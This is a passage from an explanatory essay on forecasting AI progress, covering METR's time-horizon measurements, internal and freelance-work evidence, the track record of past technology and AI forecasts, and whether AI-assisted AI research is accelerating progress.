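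When success hardly depends on task length, a small change in the success rate can change the horizon greatly. If an AI improves from 45% to 55% on tasks of a given length, METR's formula with a typical $\beta$ of 0.8 gives a horizon about 1.7 times as long. If success falls more slowly with length, so that $\beta$ is 0.1, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by 55, and someone who saw only the chart would mistake a modest gain for a huge one.

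The finding means that nobody can use METR's doubling time to predict when AI will be able to do accounting or nursing. It doesn't show that AI is bad at economic tasks or improves slowly at them. A model might do most of them well, whether they take ten minutes or ten hours.

The length of the horizon can also differ enormously between fields, as METR found for operating a computer by sight. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

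### Clean tasks and unreliable success

METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work. They come with clear instructions and don't require knowledge of a company's history. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 signs of messiness, and none had more than eight. AI did worse on the messier tasks than expected from their length, but improved about as fast on them as on the tidy ones. This suggests that messiness lowers the curve without changing its slope. The evidence is limited, however, because even the messiest tasks were tidier than writing a good research paper.

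Test designers can't easily fix this, because of how companies train AI. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Any task that a program can score can therefore be used for training. Kwa points out that to avoid overstating the models' ability, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, which is hard for an organization with far less money. METR also mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, so it may unintentionally pick work that is about to become easy for AI.

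The gap between test results and useful work is even wider when the work requires high reliability. Kwa notes that some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to spot. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.8, METR's formula would put the 98% horizon at about seven minutes. That figure is only illustrative, because METR fits the formula mainly to results far from 98%. To measure a 99% horizon properly, METR would need around 300 very different tasks at each length, more than its whole suite contained, and almost all of them would have to be free of errors. If 2% were broken, even a perfect AI would fail 2% of the time, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

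Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate, either. An engineer might need to step in half as often, but the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Kwa says that estimating how much AI speeds people up would require knowing how they divide their time between writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing the work themselves. METR's test results don't include that information.

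The meaning of the longest horizons is also unclear. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might need regular feedback from a manager to complete a three-year project, or it might need no manager at all. The difference matters for predictions of mass unemployment, but Kwa says there is no right answer, because none of the tasks in that suite involved a back-and-forth with a person.

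### Work that calls for judgment

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues used longer and more open-ended tasks, partly to measure messier work. On tasks that a program can score, growth remained exponential. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, or just under five months at METR's latest rate. But the human times for the new long tasks are again estimates, so the extended chart still has the weakness that Cunningham identified.

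The results were worse where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a job its own researchers do. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating the quality of philosophical arguments.

Press accounts differ on how close the models came. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Newsroom America quotes METR as grading newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The quoted grades deserve more weight than a headline's paraphrase. They are also compatible with the researchers' verdict, since a design can barely meet a minimum standard and still not be one a working researcher would use.

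Slow feedback is a plausible reason for the gap. A program can check in seconds whether code passes its tests, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. It may take a year to find out whether a new research direction works, and even then researchers may disagree about whether it was a good choice.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. His best example is LMCA, a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and AI models both score each argument, and a model does well if its scores are close to the experts'. Models have improved steadily for three years, and Todd calculates that they will match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. (METR used the same dataset when it tested Claude Opus 5.5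 in September.)

He also points to a test of research taste, which measures how little computation a model's experiments need to find a good way of training another model. Scores on it began rising faster around the start of 2026. GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in Harvey's benchmark of realistic legal work in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, because the usual training methods still work on them, though more slowly, and because models apply some of what they learn from other tasks.

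The examples are good evidence that AI can get better at judgment. They are weaker evidence about the hardest kinds of judgment, because each test needed a measurable definition of success. A model that agrees with experts about a finished argument hasn't shown that it can come up with a good one. The LMCA scores also can't show that a model has better judgment than the experts, because the experts' answers are the ones counted as correct. METR's test-design task is closer to real research, but the only evidence of growth there is a change of grade over a single year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

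### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct check on the curves is what AI does at work. OpenAI and Google have released figures on their own employees' use of AI, and Naam used these figures to argue that the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

He converted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of the companies' models into the time horizons that METR's trend would imply, then compared these with the length of real tasks on which the models succeed 80% of the time. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. When he used the forecasts in *AI 2027* instead of the converted scores, the ratios were 111 at OpenAI and 114 at Google.

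Naam also compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with the horizon of the best model available anywhere on September 1, which he puts at 26.7 hours. By his estimate, that is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Those numbers could be consistent with OpenAI's account of its own system, though the two may seem to conflict. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This describes what the system can do under human direction, whereas Naam was asking what it does reliably. A system could finish some three-day tasks and still fail a quarter of the half-hour ones.

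*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's follow-up report of November 18, describes how unevenly the company's agents perform. Udinmwen (2026) gives some of the figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Performance seems to depend a great deal on the kind of task, as well as its length.

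In an addendum, Naam responds to three criticisms of his analysis. The first is that the Epoch index may not be the right measure to convert. METR's November result suggests that the conversion isn't far off. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as it was for earlier models, the 80% horizon is between 7 and 10 hours. Naam's ratio of 33 implies about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models.

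Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Such a lead could explain why the ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133 when its models are compared with the best model anywhere, but not the 33 itself, which comes from comparing them with their own expected performance.

The third, that some real tasks are impossible, is more damaging. An employee may, for example, ask the agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or use data it isn't allowed to open. If a share $e$ of tasks fails regardless of length, the chance of success becomes $(1-e)$ times what METR's formula gives. With a $\beta$ of 0.8, the horizons shrink as follows.

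| Share of tasks that always fail | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 19% | 1.8 | 42 |
| 20% | 1.9 | No 80% horizon exists |

If 19% of the tasks were impossible, that alone would produce a gap larger than either of Naam's main figures. One can test this by looking at the 50% horizon, which impossible tasks affect much less. Completing 46% of tasks that take two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Against METR's 40 hours, that is a gap of about 17, half as large as the gap at 80%. A share of impossible tasks around 10% would account for the difference between the two gaps. It would still leave AI's horizon on OpenAI's work 13 or 14 times shorter than on METR's tasks. (This is a rough calculation, since the figures may refer to different models or different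 samples of tasks.)

Much of the remaining gap could come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR timed people who were new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI measures its tasks by the time its own researchers would need, a two-hour task there might take newcomers like those METR timed 10 hours or more. The two sets of results could then reflect about the same level of AI capability.

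That would justify METR's chart as a measurement, but not as evidence that AI will replace employees. An employer compares AI with a person who already knows the job, and by that standard AI is many times less capable than the chart suggests.

Whether this gap only delays supersession depends on how fast time horizons grow. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's recent rate and about three years at the original one. Naam denies that the gap will close at these rates, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that slower growth continued for years, it would be the best evidence yet that the curves are misleading about the growth of ability as well as its level.

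Four months is a short record, though, and OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. When people hand over harder tasks as soon as the AI can do the easier ones, the success rate can stay level while the AI gets much better. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. OpenAI could settle much of the question by running its older models on the work it now gives to new ones.

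### Paid freelance projects

Growth looks different on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers were paid to do. An agent succeeds when people judge its result at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

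In 13 months, the best agent's success rate rose from one project in 40 to two in five. Someone had paid for these projects, and people judged the finished work, so the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves quickly only at artificial tests. The score also doubled between models released within a few months of each other, so progress on real work doesn't always lag far behind progress on benchmarks.

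A client would still have rejected almost three fifths of the best agent's projects. That success rate is well below the 80% that Naam uses, so rapid growth on the index doesn't contradict his claim that AI is unreliable.

Freelance projects also suit AI better than most jobs do. A freelancer usually starts out knowing only what the brief contains about the client's business, much like the people METR timed, and an AI agent can start from the same brief. To replace an employee of ten years with AI, a company would have to write down what that person knows about its customers, old software and the reasons behind past decisions, or give the AI some other way to learn it.

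## How earlier extrapolations turned out

Extrapolating a capability curve can give the wrong date even when the curve measures the right ability, because growth may later speed up or slow down. People have extrapolated technological trends for long enough that we can check how often this happened and how large the errors were.

### Trends in the cost of technology

The largest tests use prices. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

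In one formula, which generalizes Moore's Law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. In another, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. Their forecasts were similar because production usually grew exponentially, so total production doubled at fairly regular intervals. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their comparison.

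Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to project that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. They projected 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error is a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth. They assumed that each year's cost changes by an average rate plus a random shock, and that the next year starts from wherever the shock left it. If $K$ is the usual size of a shock, $m$ the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and $\tau$ the number of years ahead, the typical error in the natural logarithm of the cost is

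$$K \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)}$$

The $\tau$ term in the inner brackets comes from accumulated shocks, and the $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in estimating the slope. The slope error becomes larger once the forecast covers a longer period than the historical record.

Transistor prices fell by about 39% a year, with a $K$ of 0.24. For a forecaster with ten years of data, the formula gives these errors.

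| Years ahead | Price wrong by a factor of | Date wrong by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 7 months |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.5 years |
| 20 | 8 | 4 years |

Because the price falls about 22,000-fold in 20 years, an eightfold error amounts to being four years early or late. Farmer and Lafond checked their method against 6,391 hindcasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. Its predicted errors matched the real ones well once they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. This allowance makes the predicted errors somewhat larger than those in the table.

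These results make extrapolation look a little more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, corn and nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known to leave out nuclear power, and for several decades experts underestimated its future cost in the United States by a factor of about three.

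### From prices to abilities

A watt of solar capacity does the same job whenever someone buys it. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies whose unit stayed the same throughout, and AI has no such unit. Researchers replace benchmarks as they saturate, and METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% when METR revised its tasks.

Abilities can also stop improving while costs keep falling. The DC-3 airliner of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometers an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at almost three times that speed. If speed had tripled again by 1980, airliners would have cruised at nearly 3,000 kilometers an hour. Concorde reached about 2,200, but airlines retired it in 2003, and today's airliners fly slightly slower than the 707, though tickets are much cheaper. Engineers could have built faster airliners, but few passengers would have paid for the fuel. Buyers of AI have so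 far been willing to pay for more ability, and the trend depends partly on whether they keep doing so.

Some forecasters plot AI progress against training computation instead of time, much as Wright plotted cost against production. Evidence from other technologies suggests this won't prevent most forecasting errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on Wright's law and on Moore's law, which plots cost against time, usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

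### Dated predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and like older predictions that had already failed. Most of these people were relying on judgment, so their poor record is a strong reason not to trust a date just because an expert is confident of it, but a weaker reason to doubt extrapolations from measurements.

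Moravec and Kurzweil did extrapolate a measured quantity, and their hardware forecasts can be checked separately from their forecasts of ability. Moravec expected $1,000 to buy $10^{14}$ instructions per second in the 2020s. In January 2025, Nvidia released a graphics card that performs about $10^{14}$ floating-point operations per second, at a list price of $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. If the two kinds of operation are treated as equivalent, he was right. Computing power per dollar doubled 17 to 18 times in 27 years, or about once every 18 months, the slower of the two rates he considered.

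Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second by around 2023. Nvidia's best consumer card that year delivered 50 to 400 times less per dollar, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Kurzweil had expected growth to keep accelerating, but it slowed. If price-performance improves 1.32-fold a year, as Cotra assumed, closing the gap will take another 14 to 22 years.

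Their forecasts of ability have been less accurate so far. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected that by 2010 there would be person-sized robots that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Of these tasks, robots in 2010 could do only the vacuuming. Armstrong later had volunteers grade the predictions for 2019 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, and they judged more than half to be false, a much worse result than for his predictions for 2009. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for AI that matches people at every task is still open, and looks far more plausible now than it did to most researchers in 2001. But he thought the software would come largely from scanning brains, so even a correct date would only partly vindicate his reasoning.

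Cotra's 2020 report gave 2052 as her median date for transformative AI. Two years later she had moved it to about 2040. Surveys of AI researchers have also shifted abruptly. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved up 13 years, and the date for the full automation of labor moved up 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. Such a large change in one year suggests that the earlier date was weak evidence of when labor would be fully automated.

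### Forecasts made since 2022

Recent forecasts are easier to score because they concern specific numbers. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI on three benchmarks.

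The forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. So the forecasters were not simply biased against progress. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individuals failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the median of their forecasts did not clearly beat it. This is good evidence for extrapolation over judgment, although the algorithm benefited from questions about things that change slowly.

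METR's March 2025 trend implied a time horizon of 6.6 hours for April 2026, which was too low by a factor of at least 2.4. Kwa and colleagues had noted that growth might recently have sped up, so a careful reader in 2025 had two possible growth rates and little data to decide between them.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published an unusually large number of dated predictions in *AI 2027* (April 2025). In their scenario, superhuman AI arrives in 2027, which they considered the single most likely year, though their median estimates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. If they were well calibrated, events would probably move more slowly than the scenario.

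Progress in 2025 was mostly slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June, though its annualized revenue at the end of the year was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, puts overall progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the progress predicted for one year would take about 18 months.

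The gap then narrowed. An update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace by July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90% in August. Both are the forecasters' own grades. An independent tally, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), found 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only 4 behind. The other 22 were still emerging or untestable, so the success rate is 51% if they are counted and 87% if they are excluded.

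The forecasters' timelines changed with the news, lengthening during 2025 and shortening in 2026. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because Kokotajlo had cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. By August it was November 2027, about two years earlier than at the start of the year.

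How well the scenario has done also depends on the measure. Its central trajectory required an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours, it is at most a twelfth of that. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that the speedup of AI research by AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

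Cotra's forecast for 2026 went out of date even faster. On January 14, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

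She was reacting to a noisy number. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that excluding the public tasks shortens that model's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours. But she had other evidence, since the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. The 40-hour horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is well above her original median but far below her revised guess, so she may have overcorrected.

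Other forecasters were also too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that most members of a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, a level AI reached in April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that experts expected 8 hours by 2030, which GPT-6 Astra may already have reached. Todd also expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it scored 94% in September. He found that only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

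| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: $10^{14}$ instructions per second for $1,000 | 1998 | 2020s | About 2025 |
| Kurzweil: $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second for $1,000 | 2001 | About 2023 | 50 to 400 times short in 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI researchers surveyed: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | December 2024 | About 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |
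| METR trend: 50% horizon in April 2026 | March 2025 | 6.6 hours | 16 hours or more |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | April 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | After August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Forecasting panel: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | After August 2025 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
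| Cotra: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November |
| Forecasting panel: 80% horizon of 8 hours | June 2026 | 2030 | Possibly reached by November 2026 |

### How the forecasts went wrong

In most of the recent misses, the quantity kept growing but at a different rate than forecast. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Growth can also slow. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first and every two years later. After 20 years at the slower rate, a forecast that assumed yearly doubling would have been about a thousand times too high.

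An error of meaning occurs when a forecast gets the number right but the expected effect doesn't follow. The hardware Moravec predicted came on time, but the household robots he expected it to make possible did not. At the start of 2026, METR's 80% horizon was almost exactly on one of the trajectories behind *AI 2027*, but the AI Futures Project judged that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had assumed. It had lowered its estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025, a period in which a METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

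AI can also have a predicted effect before its time horizon reaches the length forecasters thought necessary. Kokotajlo first thought that automating a company's coding would require an 80% horizon of three years, then cut this to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Cotra argues that most year-long software projects are made up of shorter tasks. If so, AI agents that reliably manage 80-hour tasks might complete much larger projects by dividing up the work, and a forecaster waiting for a one-year horizon would expect this too late. She doubts that this will work fully, because someone still has to understand the project well enough to divide it.

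Selection bias is harder to see in any single forecast. Extrapolation seems more reliable than it is because people remember trends that continued, like Moore's Law, and forget that airliners stopped getting faster. METR's chart became famous partly because its line kept going up, while few people still discuss the disappointing SWE-bench scores of 2025. Forecasters can avoid this bias by choosing the questions before anyone knows the answers, as in the 2022 tournament. Extrapolation did well there too, but 134 of the 172 questions have yet to resolve.

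A forecaster can also predict a trend correctly but misjudge how people will respond to it. The two-year scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades the essay series that includes Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI*. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still undecided. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would lose their importance. That outcome depended on what companies chose to release.

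### One, five and twenty years ahead

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of how far to trust the time-horizon trend. They found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks. The size of the shocks, $K$, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in logarithms. A seven-month doubling time is a rate of 1.19, so $K$ would be 0.92. This goes beyond their data, which covers costs, and their fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, had a rate of only 0.84.

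With six years of data, the typical error one year ahead is then a factor of 3.6, so METR's miss by a factor of 2.4 or more is well within the expected range. Extending the recent trend is still the best method for forecasting a year ahead, provided the forecaster gives a range of several-fold in both directions. Predictions of particular events are less dependable. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions and counts 33 as hits.

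A forecast made five years ahead typically misses the date by about three years. If the trend puts some level of ability in 2031, it could easily come in 2028 or 2034. No AI capability curve has yet passed a five-year test, since METR published its trend only 21 months ago. Training budgets could also reach the limit that Cotra assumed within five years, and the formula doesn't account for that kind of change.

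Over twenty years the formula gives an error of about nine years, but the bigger problem is that the horizon stops being a meaningful measure. Doubling every seven months for that long would turn a horizon of 16 hours into one of about 170 million working years, and nobody can say what that would mean for anyone's job. Moravec's success shows that a twenty-year forecast can work for the price of computation, which stays meaningful however far it falls. Forecasts of ability that far ahead have to rely on judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI at 2050 if it comes this century, with the middle half of their probability between 2039 and 2065. Selecting the forecasters with the best short-term records doesn't narrow the range, because accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost uncorrelated with participants' beliefs about the risks by 2100.

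## Whether AI doing AI research will make progress faster

Growth in time horizons sped up after 2024, and most forecasters underestimated it. AI itself may be part of the reason. AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyze results, so each improvement could bring the next one sooner. If this effect is weak, capability curves will keep their old slope, or flatten as chips and data run short. If it is strong enough, they will steepen even without more computing power, resulting in the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965.

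A single speed-up matters much less than a continuing one. If AI doubled the pace of research once and never raised it again, ten years' worth of progress would take five years. If each gain made the next one quicker, the first five years' worth might take two years and the rest only a few months.

### The feedback loop

Economists have a simple model of how research produces growth, and several AI forecasters have adapted it. Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computation. Research labor $L$ and the computing power available for experiments $C$ together improve it:

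$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,\frac{L^{a}\,C^{1-a}}{S^{b}}$$

The left side is the growth rate of $S$, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor counts relative to experiments, and $b$ sets how quickly further gains get harder to find. To close the loop, suppose that AI does nearly all the research, so labor depends on the quality of the software: $L$ is proportional to $S^{\lambda}$. With computing power fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to $S^{a\lambda - b}$, and it rises over time if

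$$a\lambda > b$$

In words, better software has to add to research effort faster than it uses up the easy ideas.

Suppose that doubling $S$ multiplies research labor by four ($\lambda$ = 2), and that labor and experiments count equally ($a$ = 0.5). Total research effort then doubles with each doubling of $S$. If the first doubling takes six months, the time each later doubling takes depends on how much more effort it needs than the one before.

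| Effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for the second doubling | Time for the first five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 30 months |
| 3 times | 9 months | 79 months |

In the top row, the doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 24 months. Real software would reach some limit first, but it might improve enormously before then. In the bottom row, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. A company can make up for this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more computers, as AI companies have done all along.

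As long as people do most of the research, better software adds less to total labor than this model assumes. The loop should therefore be weak at first and get stronger as AI takes over more of the work.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The best evidence is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, which found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity grew no faster than before.

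This shows that $b$ is above zero, but the loop can still run away if $a\lambda$ is larger than $b$. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over 21 or 22 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the last. Such a field would speed up easily if its products did the research. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of productivity takes roughly eight times as much effort as the last, which would stop almost any loop. Nobody knows whether AI research is more like chip research or the whole economy.

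Thorstad's next objection is that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If half the time in a research project goes to waiting for experiments, and nothing can shorten the wait, then even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace. The equation above has no such cap, because it lets extra labor make up for scarce experiments to some extent, for example by designing them better. In a note from July, Kwa (2026) found some evidence against a hard cap within the researchers' own work. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had taken up half their time, and code were useless without a matching amount of other work, the increase could not have exceeded twofold. (The inference is weaker if much of the new code does nothing useful, as Kwa says may be the case.)

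Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in ability. For example, chess programs gained rating points at a fairly steady rate while computers became exponentially faster. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the units, as with the Epoch index and time horizons. The loop depends on how much research labor a given gain in ability provides, and neither chess ratings nor benchmark scores measure that directly.

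These objections don't rule out an explosion, but together they show that AI being able to do research isn't enough to guarantee one. Thorstad also argued that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and when he wrote, nobody had measured AI speeding up AI research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

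The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company hasn't released. In METR's central analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most fit about equally well.

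METR was confident that the company hadn't simply begun to scale up training computation faster. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up as of October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Eighty percent of a 90% increase is 72%, close to the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues derive from the assessment. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would have raised the pace by only about a quarter.

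The 80% figure is a judgment, and outsiders have little to check it against. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible reason, and METR took no payment from the company. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR about why progress sped up, which is the most important question for the feedback loop.

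Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the report, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

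For now, AI mostly helps people do research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon. The benchmarks consist mainly of work that a program or another model can grade, so the doubling may not extend to tasks that call for judgment.

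### Other lines through the same points

METR drew one line through Anthropic's scores up to October 2025 and a steeper one after that. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redraws the graph with several alternatives that the data also allow. In one, scores jump when the Mythos models appear and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. In another, the steeper line starts ten weeks after Anthropic's researchers got an early version of Mythos Preview, to give them time to learn to use it, and scores then rise 1.69 times as fast as before.

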